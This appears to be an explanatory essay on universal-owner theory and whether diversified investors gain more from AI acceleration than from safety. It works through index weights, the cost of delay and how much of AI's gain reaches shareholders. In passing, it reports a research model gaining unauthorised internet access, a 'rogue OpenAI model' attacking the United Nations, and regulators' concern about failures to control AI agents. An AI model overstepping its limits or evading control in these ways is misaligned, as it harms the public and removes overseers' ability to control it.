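# Whether diversified investors gain more from AI acceleration than from AI safety

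## What is a universal owner, and why might it differ with an AI company?

A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. The usual examples are big public pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. Since the 1990s, some investors and scholars have argued that such an owner should sometimes restrain a company it owns, because the damage that company does elsewhere lowers the value of the owner's other shares.

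Artificial intelligence is a difficult case for this theory. AI-related companies make up between a third and a half of the US stock index by value, so a diversified fund profits directly when they grow. Many other companies in the fund also hope to profit from the AI companies' products. But the fund would bear part of the loss if AI caused a failure across the economy. Whether the fund gains more financially from faster development or from more caution depends on which effect is larger.

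Investors have only recently begun to work on this question. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drew on roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries and described a field that pays little attention to what investors could do. Federated Hermes, an asset manager, listed AI with the climate transition and geopolitics in its *Stewardship 2026 Outlook* (2025) among the forces affecting stewardship, meaning an investor's use of votes, meetings and public pressure to influence the companies it owns. It added that universal owners care about absolute returns as well as relative ones. If the whole market drops by a fifth, a pension fund that also drops by a fifth has matched its benchmark, but the pensioners' savings in it are still worth a fifth less.

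### Owning the whole market

An index fund buys every share on a published list, in proportion to each company's market value. Its fees are low because nobody has to pick stocks. A fund whose list covers nearly all listed companies holds a market-wide portfolio. The asset owner is the institution whose money is invested, such as a pension fund. The asset manager is the firm that invests the money for a fee, and the largest managers of index funds are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Irvin (2022), in *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism*, counts the biggest index funds as universal owners too, though he thinks public pension funds fit the idea better. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) noted that savers can be several steps removed from the votes attached to the shares their money buys.

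The reason for owning the whole market comes from modern portfolio theory, which the economist Harry Markowitz set out in 1952. Gordon (2022) bases his argument in *Systematic Stewardship* on this theory. Investors care about risk as well as expected return, and much of a share's risk is idiosyncratic, meaning specific to that company, such as a failed drug trial or a bad acquisition. Such events barely affect an investor with thousands of holdings, because good and bad surprises roughly cancel out. Systematic risk, such as the risk of a banking collapse, affects the whole market at once, so buying more companies doesn't remove it.

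Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, argues that improving individual companies often does little for a diversified shareholder. Suppose a shareholder helps Burger King run its restaurants better. Most of the new customers will probably come from McDonald's, and an index fund owns both. He writes that growth across the whole portfolio typically comes from technology, demography and the state of the overall economy. He was not writing about AI, but a technology that most industries can use is one of the few things that could change the value of nearly everything a universal owner holds.

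An externality is a cost or benefit of a company's action that falls on others. Suppose a chemical plant saves money by discharging waste into a river, and a brewery downstream has to buy filters as a result. An investor who owns only the plant gains, but an investor who owns equal shares of both loses money if the filters cost more than the plant saved.

### How the argument developed

According to Urwin's *Pension Funds as Universal Owners* (2011), the term "universal owner" was first used in 1996 by Robert Monks and Nell Minow, two American campaigners for shareholder rights. They had pension funds in mind and argued, in a passage that Gordon quotes, that such funds could concern themselves with pollution, vocational education and retraining, while an owner tied to one company or industry would reject these as costs that put it behind its competitors.

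Also in 1996, Hansen and Lott made the point in economic terms in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*. If companies impose externalities on one another, diversified shareholders want each company to maximise the value of the whole portfolio rather than its own value. This applies whenever one company's actions change another's value, even if the externality is "pecuniary", meaning that it works only through prices, such as a rival's lost sales.

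Hawley and Williams turned the idea into a programme in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). They argued that pension funds and similar institutions had come to own almost half of American corporate equity, and that such broad holdings had made them universal owners, whether or not they had planned it. A conference followed in 2006 and a journal issue in 2007. Hawley (2011), in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics*, later wrote that a universal owner's long-term interests coincide with those of the economy "to a large degree", which is an important qualification.

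Urwin, then at the consultancy Towers Watson, describes three ways a cost caused by a company can return to its owner: through that company's shares, through the owner's other shares, and through costs that society bears in common. For environmental damage, he lists insurance premiums, taxes, more expensive inputs and physical damage from disasters. He also cites an estimate that the 3,000 largest listed companies caused about $2.15 trillion of environmental damage in 2008, equal to 6.7% of their revenue. Greenhouse gas emissions accounted for two thirds of that, at an assumed $85 a ton. The estimate covers total damage, but an investor needs to know how much of it falls on its own holdings.

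Urwin's main example is the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, when BP at one point lost around half its market value. Irvin separates this kind of case, where the cost returns to the company that caused it, from the universal owner's concern. Investors who screen companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds treat an externality as a risk because regulators or public opinion may one day force the polluter to pay for it. A universal owner is already paying through its other holdings, even if nobody ever catches the polluter.

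The best-known worked example of the theory comes from the legal scholar Madison Condon's *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), which Gordon summarises. Condon supposed that shareholders forced a massive production cut at ExxonMobil, whose products account for roughly 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. She used an economic model that links emissions to world output to show that a diversified investor could gain overall even if ExxonMobil's shares fell sharply. The argument's weakness is that other producers, including state oil companies that no index fund owns, might pump the oil instead. The investor would then have lost value at ExxonMobil and avoided very little warming.

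Gordon's 2022 argument is about reducing risk, whereas Condon's is about whether gains and losses across the portfolio add up to a higher expected return. He wants index funds to work on the dangers that diversification cannot remove, and he names climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability. If activist investors press a very large bank to take bigger risks, an index fund should consider backing the bank's cautious management, because Lehman Brothers' failure in 2008 showed that one bank can drag down a whole portfolio. If a company resists layoffs at some cost to profit, a fund could support it on the view that mass layoffs threaten social stability. Gordon accepts that such choices may lower expected returns on part of the portfolio in exchange for less risk.

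He also distinguishes the bank, whose failure alone can set off a crisis, from the oil company, whose emissions alone could not. A leading AI developer might resemble either one. If a single reckless release could disrupt the economy, the developer is like Lehman, and restraining the developer removes the risk. If a competitor would release much the same system a few weeks later, the developer is closer to ExxonMobil. The legal scholars Enriques and Romano propose a similar distinction in company law. They would have most firms maximise their own value, and would use the preferences of portfolio-wide shareholders to reduce the risk of catastrophic externalities only at the firms they call central.

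### The owner's arithmetic

The theory comes down to a short inequality. Take an investor that owns the same fraction of every listed company, and let one company consider some action. Write G for what the acting company gains, B for what the action adds to the investor's other holdings, and H for the total expected harm to everyone else. Let s be the internalised share, the part of the harm that returns to the investor through its other holdings. The investor favours the action when

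G + B > s × H.

A fund that owns 1% of every company receives 1% of each gain and loss, so whether it gains or loses overall doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Size does affect whether anyone listens to the fund, which is one of several practical and legal doubts about the theory. In *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, Kahan and Rock (2023) ask whether investors should use their influence this way when it lowers the value of the company concerned.

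In a hypothetical example, an AI lab can gain $10 billion by releasing a system early, but the early release causes $50 billion of expected harm. The example assumes for now that other companies gain nothing.

| Internalised share | Harm that lands on listed companies | Net change for all listed companies | Result for a fund with 1% of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $15 billion | −$5 billion | −$50 million |
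| 20% | $10 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | $7.5 billion | +$2.5 billion | +$25 million |

The lab wants to release in every row. The universal owner objects in the first row and approves in the last, with the break-even point at 20%. Counting only these two items, the world is $40 billion worse off in every row. Gordon writes of climate stewardship that "there is no trade-off between investor welfare and social welfare", which may be close to true for a harm that runs through the whole economy. It is false in the bottom row, where the release is profitable for the portfolio but very bad for everybody else.

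The internalised share therefore depends heavily on who is harmed. A software failure that shuts banks, ports and hospitals for a week would badly hurt listed companies, but fraud against pensioners or a loss of privacy mostly hurts households and barely affects share prices. Gordon makes related points against the grander claims for universal ownership. Much of the economy is privately held and so outside the portfolio, share ownership is concentrated among the rich, and the people whose savings are at stake have interests beyond their savings. Each is a reason to expect the internalised share to be well below 100%.

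Small changes to the set-up can reverse the answer at 15%. If the index fund holds the lab at only half the weight of its other companies, because many of the lab's shares are still in private hands, the lab's gain counts as $5 billion against $7.5 billion of harm, and the owner objects. The owner also objects if $4 billion of the lab's $10 billion gain comes out of the profits of listed competitors, which makes B minus $4 billion.

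Risk aversion can also turn an investor's approval into refusal. An expected harm of $50 billion might be a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster. Gordon's investor would pay more than the expected loss to avoid that risk, and in the 15% case a premium of just over a third is enough to make the investor refuse.

As in the ExxonMobil case, H must include only the harm that the action adds, given what others will do. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous system anyway, H might be $5 billion rather than $50 billion, and an owner with an internalised share of 30% would let the lab go ahead.

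### More speed as well as less

The inequality does not necessarily imply restraint, although the theory is known as an argument for it because most writing on universal owners concerns pollution. Urwin notes that externalities can be positive, and Irvin lists research and development alongside climate change and drug pricing among the externalities that affect portfolio returns. A company that invents something useful usually captures only part of its value. Customers, suppliers and imitators get the rest, and a universal owner holds shares in many of them.

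*Innovation* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from outside AI. It studies common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in several companies that affect one another. Companies normally innovate too little, because others benefit from their inventions without paying for them. In the paper's model, common ownership reduces this problem, because the owners also profit from the other companies' gains. But when an invention merely takes customers from a competitor, common owners have reason to want less of it. The data fit this pattern, with a stronger link between common ownership and innovation among companies with similar technology and a weaker one among companies that sell similar products. These are associations across ordinary firms, so they are little help in estimating how large either effect would be for AI. They do show the same kind of owner favoring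 more innovation in some industries and less in others. Both effects plausibly apply to an AI lab, because its technology spreads widely and its rivals sell nearly the same thing.

The direction is easiest to see at the margin. Call the pace of development p. A lab that looks only to its own profit will speed up until a little more speed would add nothing, so at its chosen pace the slope of G is zero. The lab's profit therefore drops out of the comparison, and two slopes remain. The universal owner would like the lab to go slightly faster if

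B′(p) > s × H′(p),

and slightly slower if the inequality runs the other way. B′ is what a little more speed adds to the owner's other holdings, and H′ is the harm it adds. An owner who knows that AI is dangerous but knows neither of these slopes cannot yet say which way to push.

In another invented case, the universal owner wants an earlier release than the lab does. The lab could open its newest model to outside developers two months early, which would cost it $2 billion in lost exclusive sales. Other listed companies would gain $6 billion from the early access. Expected harm would rise by $20 billion, and listed companies would bear 15% of that, or $3 billion. The lab refuses because it would lose money. The universal owner would gain $1 billion overall, so it presses for the release. Society would be better off with the lab's refusal unless households gained another $16 billion or more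 from the early release.

An owner who considers only share values can also be too cautious about AI. If an AI tool let patients treat a condition at home for almost nothing, they would gain a great deal, but the listed companies that now sell the treatment would lose revenue, and share values would mainly reflect that loss.

Gordon's version of the theory leans towards restraint because it starts from risk. He sets aside policies that raise returns across the economy, such as education and infrastructure, arguing that governments choose them and fund managers are poorly placed to judge them. That exclusion is harder to defend for AI, because companies in the portfolio largely choose its pace. A manager who claims to be able to assess the danger of a fast release can also hardly decline to assess the benefits.

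### What the owner has to decide

Acceleration means developing or deploying more capable AI sooner than would otherwise happen. Safety measures are spending, testing, limits or delay meant to lower the chance or size of harm from AI. Both terms describe changes from the current course, not a choice between AI and no AI. A universal owner that expects AI to double the value of its portfolio might still prefer that a particular system arrive three months later, if the delay removes enough risk. It might also oppose a delay that would not reduce the danger, even if it believes AI is very dangerous.

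Some safety measures also protect or increase a company's own profit. Better practice on the drilling rig would have saved BP's shareholders a great deal of money, and a lab that catches a serious fault before release may avoid a recall, a lawsuit or the loss of its largest customers. Banks and hospitals may also buy sooner from a developer they trust, so safety work can speed up deployment. A lab that understands its own interest will take these measures without being pushed, and its diversified shareholders will agree with it.

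A universal owner and an AI lab can disagree over measures that cost the lab more than they return to it. Suppose a further round of testing has a net cost to the lab of $1 billion and removes $5 billion of expected harm to others. With an internalised share of 30%, the testing is worth $1.5 billion to the rest of the portfolio, and a universal owner should want the lab to do it. At 15% it is worth only $750 million, so the owner sides with the lab against testing, even though the testing would have spared people outside the portfolio more than $4 billion of expected harm.

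## How much does a market-wide portfolio depend on AI, and what would delay cost it?

Published estimates of AI's weight in the stock market range from about a quarter to about a half. They differ mostly because they count different companies as AI and measure them against different indexes.

The narrowest common count of AI exposure includes only the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. In May 2026 they made up roughly 35% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, up from about 12% a decade earlier, according to Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026). That report is a weak source, since it was partly drafted by AI and took the number from a personal-finance website, but the number is consistent with a Bank of England figure reported by the chamber of commerce AGCC.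 In 2025 the Bank put the five largest companies alone at nearly 30% of the index, the highest level in half a century. Both figures are imprecise measures of AI exposure, because they include Apple, which earns most of its money from phones, and leave out smaller chipmakers that depend on AI spending.

Analysts at J.P. Morgan choose companies by their exposure to AI instead of their size. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) used their basket of 30 heavily affected companies, including some in property and utilities, and found that it had grown from 26% of the S&P 500 in late 2022 to 44% in October 2025. A year later, Bianco's *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (2026) used a longer J.P. Morgan list of 41 companies and got 48.68%. That list has 29 direct AI companies, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. The July edition of the Bank of England's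 *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also got about half, by counting the companies that AI-themed investment funds hold. So "about half" is a reasonable figure for mid-to-late 2026, if the list is meant to cover every company that sells into the AI build-out. The figure may have fallen since, as Nvidia's stock fell more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026).

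A universal owner usually holds shares worldwide, which lowers the weight of AI in its portfolio. In the MSCI All Country World Index, a standard global benchmark, US companies account for about 64% and the ten largest of them for about 25%, according to Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?*. Those ten make up about 39% of the index's US part, which is consistent with the seven companies' slightly lower 35% of the S&P 500. If Bianco's percentage holds for US shares generally, American AI-related companies are about 31% of the world index (64% × 48.68%). Asian chipmakers such as Samsung and SK Hynix would add to that.

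Shares are also only part of what a pension fund owns. *State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion Riding on Tumbling AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cites the Equable Institute, an American nonprofit that studies public pensions. Equable found that 51 large AI-related companies made up 35.1% of the listed shares that US state and local funds reported in June 2026. But AI exposure was only 9% to 11% of the funds' $6.42 trillion in total assets, which also include bonds, property and private companies.

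### Are the AI labs in the index?

The companies that build the most capable models are only now entering the main indexes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on 19 November 2026. By 3 December it was worth $1.58 trillion, just behind Meta, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). It joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gave 11 December as the likely date for it to join the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand of the largest US companies. Both index providers shortened their waiting periods this year, and SpaceX, partly an AI company, entered both indexes within a month of its listing in June.

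The S&P 500 is slower to add new companies. *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)* (Terzo, 2026) reports that one of the index's rules could keep Anthropic out for at least 12 months. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. In early December, a saver with an S&P 500 fund therefore owns no Anthropic or OpenAI shares directly, but the fund does hold Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which have each invested in at least one of the two.

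Index funds will also start with a small stake in Anthropic. Business Standard reported an estimate by the bank Berenberg that these funds could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month. At the prices of the first weeks, $19 billion is between 1% and 2% of the company. Funds that track the whole market usually own a much larger fraction of an established company, so for now they receive a smaller share of Anthropic's gains than they bear of any damage it does to their other holdings.

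### Why a large weight is not a gain from speed

Investors cannot tell from a company's weight in an index whether they would profit from faster AI. A company might make up 8% of the index and earn the same, or even less, if the next generation of models arrives in March rather than December.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that seemed to need far less computing power than its rivals. AI had become cheaper and more widely available, yet many of the companies that supply its chips, power and equipment lost value. The Bank of England treated the episode as a natural experiment, since an advance in algorithms can hurt companies whose profits depend on growing hardware orders.

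News of a possible slowdown can also move AI companies' shares in opposite directions. Over the weekend before Monday 14 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers should slow down to deal with safety risks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. That Monday, Nvidia fell more than 3%, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) argues that the shares diverged because Nvidia needs the other companies to keep buying its products, while some of those buyers could profit by cutting back. Common measures of AI's share of the market include all four companies.

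Cambridge Associates put the combined 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at roughly $760 billion. By 2030 their yearly depreciation, the accounting charge for equipment wearing out, could reach about $400 billion, roughly equal to their combined profits in 2025. If each is building mainly because the others are, a slower race could raise their profits.

For a universal owner, much of this spending moves money from one holding to another, as when Microsoft pays Nvidia for chips. The owner gains from the build-out only if customers eventually pay more for AI than the data centres, electricity and staff cost, and it gains from speed only if going faster raises that surplus or brings it forward. Utilities are less dependent on AI. Cambridge Associates pointed out that power companies and makers of electrical equipment also have customers who are replacing old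 grids or electrifying factories, so a pause in AI would leave a good part of their business intact.

### What a year's delay would cost

A simple calculation gives a starting point for the cost of delay. The value of a company is the sum of its future profits, with later profits counting for less. If profits in successive years are D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, and r is the discount rate, meaning the yearly return that investors demand, then

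V = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

If every profit arrives one year late but is otherwise the same, each term is divided by another 1 + r, and the company is worth V/(1 + r). At a discount rate of 8%, it loses 1 − 1/1.08, or 7.4%, of its value. If this happens to companies that make up 48.68% of an index, and nothing else changes, the index loses 3.6%. A one-month delay would lower the index by about 0.31%. A fund with $100 billion in the S&P 500 would lose $3.6 billion from a one-year delay, or about $310 million from a one-month delay.

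The result depends on which portfolio the owner has in mind.

| Portfolio | AI weight | Cost of a one-year delay | Cost of a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, Bianco's 41 companies | 48.68% | 3.6% | 0.31% |
| S&P 500, seven largest technology companies | 35% | 2.6% | 0.22% |
| World index, US AI-related companies only | 31% | 2.3% | 0.20% |
| US public pension funds, all assets | 9–11% | 0.7–0.8% | 0.06–0.07% |

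The discount rate matters as well. At 6% the figure in the top row falls to 2.8%, and at 10% it rises to 4.4%.

These figures are probably too high as a measure of lost profits, because they assume that the companies earn nothing for a year. Microsoft would go on selling office software during any pause in AI. A more realistic version lets profits stay at next year's expected level for one extra year before growth resumes. The owner still waits a year for the growth, but collects a year's profit in the meantime. If y is a year's profit divided by the share price, and all profit goes to shareholders, the loss becomes

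(r − y)/(1 + r).

In October 2025 the typical AI stock in J.P. Morgan's basket cost 31 times its expected profit for the coming year, according to the Bank of England. That makes y, the expected profit as a share of the price, about 3.2%. The loss is then 4.4% of the AI companies' value, or about 2.2% of the S&P 500.

Even that may be too much, since search advertising and cloud storage would keep growing without new AI models. The S&P 500 as a whole traded at 19 times expected profit at the time. If AI companies had traded at that multiple, they would have been worth 39% less. If that 39% is treated as the part of their value that rests on future AI profits, and only that part is delayed, the cost to the index drops to 1.4%. European Central Bank (ECB) figures give a similar result. Large technology companies made up 31.1% of the S&P 500's value but earned only 20.8% of its profits, according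 to MEXC's *ECB warns that Big Tech's valuation to earnings gap raises serious valuation* (2025). About a third of their value was therefore a premium over the average company, and delaying a third of the AI companies' value by a year costs the index 1.2%. The method is crude because investors also pay premiums for reasons other than AI, and the ordinary multiple of 19 already includes some AI growth.

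Most proposed delays are also narrower than this. A lab that holds back its newest model for three months can still sell the previous one, and its competitors' profits are not delayed.

The loss could also be higher. The calculation assumes that delay wouldn't affect the other half of the index, although many of those companies expect AI to cut their costs. If a tenth of their value depends on such savings, a one-year delay adds about 0.4 percentage points to the loss. Delay can also waste hardware, because chips age even when idle. A data centre with a five-year useful life loses a fifth of its cost if it stands idle for a year. An investor would therefore prefer a delay that companies can anticipate, so that they can postpone spending as well as revenue. A pause that stops only the training of new models wastes less, since the same chips can serve existing customers.

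Share prices could also fall by far more than the lost time justifies. A year's delay might make investors nervous enough to demand a yearly return of 8.5% instead of 8%. If a company is priced at 31 times its annual profit, and that profit grows steadily and all goes to shareholders, the extra half a percentage point lowers its price by about 13%, nearly twice the loss from the delay itself. Borrowing can deepen the fall, because funds that bet with borrowed money may have to sell when prices drop. The Bank of England reported that hedge funds' balances with the brokers that finance their share positions had risen by around 40% in a year.

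A sell-off in November 2026 suggests that this effect is real. Democratic victories in the US midterm elections raised fears of moratoriums on new data centres, and on 5 November the Nasdaq-100 lost about 6.3% and Nvidia 9.26%, as Ehsan reported. If every company in the Nasdaq-100 were an AI company, a guaranteed one-year delay would cost the index 7.4%. It lost nearly that much in a day over a somewhat greater chance of local building bans. Investors may have expected some profits to disappear rather than arrive late, or they may have overreacted.

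A pension fund with liabilities decades away should care more about lost profits than about a fall in prices that later reverses, provided it doesn't have to sell in between. Measured by lost profits, a one-year delay to all AI profits costs an S&P 500 portfolio between 1% and 4% of its value. The lower half of that range is more plausible, unless the delay idles equipment that companies have already paid for or permanently loses them customers to a foreign competitor.

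### What the market did when AI companies paused

Two pauses at OpenAI gave investors an actual delay to react to. In August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

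Neither pause could have had a clear effect on the market. OpenAI has no listed shares, so investors could trade only shares in its suppliers, partners and competitors. The pauses were also too short. Even if a two-week delay had affected the profits of all 41 companies on Bianco's list, the calculation above gives a loss of 0.14% for the S&P 500, which is less than the index moves on most days. Other news also made any effect harder to identify. Stocks fell on 28 September, during the second pause, but Dittman (2026), in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, cited both the war between the United States and Iran and an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model.

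The reaction to the Amodei essay is better evidence, because the essay concerned the whole industry. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 0.48% on 14 September. Technology shares fell 1.67%, while communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79%. The Associated Press headline, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), described the same split. At 0.31% per month of delay, a 0.48% fall would result if investors suddenly expected all AI profits to arrive about six weeks later.

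That reading is right only if the essay caused the entire fall, and it almost certainly didn't. Oil prices rose the same day after Saudi Arabia shut a major pipeline, long-term US government bonds yielded 5.38%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. Investors also learned from the essay both that AI companies might slow down and that the people running them thought the technology was more dangerous than the market had assumed. The second piece of news could have lowered share prices even if every investor welcomed the slowdown.

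### Crashes from disappointment and crashes from harm

AI shares could crash because AI earns too little or because it does serious damage. An investor's losses would look much the same in either case, but only a crash caused by damage would be a direct argument for safety measures.

Investors had a small disappointment on 4 December 2026. Nvidia fell nearly 8%, and the S&P 500 was down 1.4% in afternoon trading, after newspapers reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets and that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing (Inquisitr, *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide*, 2026). The fall wiped out the market's gain for the week (Choe, *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks*, 2026). Better testing of OpenAI's models would not have prevented it. If anything, investors worried about missed revenue targets want a company to release more products sooner.

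The most detailed official estimate of an AI crash, in the Bank of England's July report, also assumes disappointment with AI. The Bank modelled a sudden loss of confidence in AI's productivity and profits, starting in the United States. US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens for a long time. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, with about half of that effect coming from more expensive corporate borrowing and about 36% from share prices. The Bank judged that British banks could withstand such a shock because they had already passed tests at least as severe.

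The 45% fall is a stress-test assumption, and the Bank attached no probability to it. It would also require losses well beyond AI companies. If AI companies make up half the index and the other half holds steady, AI shares would have to lose about 90% to bring the market down by 45%. A more plausible combination is a 60% fall in AI shares and a 30% fall in the rest. Companies with little connection to AI would then have to suffer badly too, through lost investment, poorer consumers and tighter credit. Bianco found that the AI and non-AI halves of the S&P 500 had recently moved slightly in opposite directions, which would reduce the market's losses in an ordinary setback, though such patterns often break down in a panic.

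Central banks became more worried over the autumn. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) said current valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and were vulnerable if the pace or form of AI adoption disappointed. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributed some of the year's price swings to doubts about how fast data centres would be built and how much they would earn. It separately discussed recent failures to control AI agents as a cyber and operational risk.

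If AI disappoints investors and share prices crash, shareholders can lose a great deal without society becoming much poorer. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lectures on financial stability, compares the AI boom with the early internet, when Yahoo faded and its investors lost money but the internet remained. If shareholders funded the investment, the losses fall mostly on them. The danger to everyone else comes from debt, particularly obscure AI debt held by banks, because losses there can interrupt lending and payments. An owner worried about this kind of crash has good reason to ask AI companies how much they are borrowing and whether they are building too much. The owner could also hold fewer AI shares, although an index fund cannot do that and still track its index.

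Safety measures might trigger a disappointment crash. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned in November that AI investment threatens financial stability if markets overvalue its returns, if profits arrive late or if public trust weakens, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Deliberately delaying AI would make profits arrive late. But a serious accident would weaken trust and could lead to regulation that reduces profits for years, so it could cause both harm and disappointment.

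Suppose an AI disaster would lower share values by 45%, which is the Bank's figure for a different kind of crash. A one-year delay that costs 3.6% then breaks even if it reduces the chance of disaster by eight percentage points. If the delay costs only 1.4%, about three points is enough. But if late profits also add two points to the chance of a 45% crash from disappointment, the delay must reduce the chance of disaster by a further two points to break even.

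## How much of AI's economic gain reaches shareholders?

The estimates of the cost of delay started from the profits that investors already expect AI companies to earn. Some of those profits will come at the expense of other companies in the same portfolio, and much of AI's economic value will never become profit. Both facts reduce what a universal owner gains from AI, and they may also change what it gains from getting AI sooner.

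### Following one gain through the portfolio

Suppose AI lets a group of listed companies save $100 billion a year. Of this, $30 billion used to go to older software vendors, and the rest to wages and other costs. The companies pay AI suppliers $25 billion for the new tools, which leaves $75 billion. Competition then pushes them to pass $60 billion of that on to customers through lower prices, so they keep $15 billion as profit.

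The AI suppliers spend $15 billion of their revenue on electricity, staff and equipment, and keep $10 billion. The software vendors' revenue falls by $30 billion and their costs by $18 billion, so their profit falls by $12 billion.

| Group | Yearly change |
|---|---|
| AI suppliers' profit | +$10 billion |
| Adopting companies' profit | +$15 billion |
| Displaced software vendors' profit | −$12 billion |
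| Customers, through lower prices | +$60 billion |
| Whole economy | +$73 billion |

The $73 billion total assumes that displaced workers and equipment are equally productive elsewhere. Shareholders of all three groups together receive $13 billion, or 18% of the gain. If the AI suppliers are unlisted, the companies in an index fund gain only $3 billion. If competition also forces the adopters to give customers another $10 billion, those companies lose $7 billion a year, even though the economy still gains $73 billion.

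In the owner's inequality, B stands for the value a lab's action adds to the rest of the portfolio. Here B is $3 billion in the milder case and minus $7 billion in the harsher one. These numbers are invented, but they show that B can be negative even when a technology makes society much richer.

### Why customers keep most of it

The first insurer to process claims with AI earns more on each policy. Once its competitors buy the same tools, one of them cuts its premiums to win business and the others have to follow. Companies keep more of the gain if they have few competitors, or if they own data or customer relationships that others can't copy. AI suppliers face the same pressure to cut prices when several labs sell models of similar quality.

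The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known estimate of how little innovators keep, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Using US data for 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the value their innovations created for society. He reached this figure by estimating that innovators at first capture about 7% of the gain, and that this extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as others catch up. If the benefit to society lasts forever and the discount rate is 9%, the innovators' part is worth

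7% × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.20) = 2.2%.

When a better model appears every few months, each one has less time to earn unusual profits. If faster releases doubled the rate at which those profits shrink, to 40% a year, innovators would keep only 1.3% of the total gain. That gain might still grow enough to make up for the smaller share going to the lab's investors.

Nordhaus's 2.2% is too low for a universal owner. It counts only the innovators' extra profit, but a universal owner also owns shares in the companies that adopt the innovations, and profits tend to grow with the economy. If AI makes the economy 10% larger and listed companies keep the same share of income, their profits rise by 10% even if AI developers earn no unusual profits. This is the main reason to expect AI's eventual arrival to benefit a market-wide portfolio.

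It is a weaker reason to want companies to spend more on AI now. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimated how much productivity would have to rise to justify the capital spending of the five big data-centre builders, which was on course in 2026 to reach nearly five times its 2022 level. They calculated that spending on the scale projected for 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. Across their scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative economic growth by 2030.

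That inference assumes that the last dollar invested just covers its cost, including the return investors require. If so, shareholders gain from the earlier, more profitable projects, but one more data centre can raise national output without making the shareholders who paid for it any richer.

### Faster growth raises interest rates

Even a real increase in future profits may not raise share prices today. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that advanced AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. The standard formula is

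r = ρ + γg + δ.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, and g is the growth rate of consumption. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. δ is the yearly chance of human extinction, which also gives people less reason to save. High interest rates could therefore mean that investors expect either a boom or a catastrophe.

Investors in shares also demand a risk premium, π. If profits grow at the same rate as consumption forever, and companies pay all of them out, then a portfolio with profits of D₁ next year is worth

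V = D₁/(r + π − g) = D₁/(ρ + π + δ + (γ − 1)g).

If γ is exactly 1, growth cancels out of the formula. With an impatience of 1%, a risk premium of 4% and no extinction risk, the discount rate for shares rises from 7% to 10% if AI raises growth from 2% to 5%. A portfolio with profits of $100 billion next year is worth $2 trillion both before and after the change.

| γ | Price at 2% growth | Price at 5% growth | Change |
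|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 times profit | 40 times profit | +60% |
| 1 | 20 times profit | 20 times profit | none |
| 2 | 14.3 times profit | 10 times profit | −30% |

Economists disagree about γ, and values of 1 and 2 are both common in their models. The companies in the portfolio would also fare very differently. In the middle row, the share price of a supermarket chain whose profits keep growing at 2% falls from 20 times profit to 12.5 times, because investors discount those profits at 10%. AI companies with faster-growing profits would have to make up for that loss.

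An owner can still benefit when its share values stay flat. In the middle row, $100 left in the portfolio for 20 years grows to $673 instead of $387. Fixed, inflation-proof pensions also become cheaper for a pension fund to finance. To pay $100 in 20 years, the fund needs $55 today at a real interest rate of 3%, but only $31 at 6%. A fund that already holds bonds matched to those pensions gains nothing from this, because the bonds lose value too.

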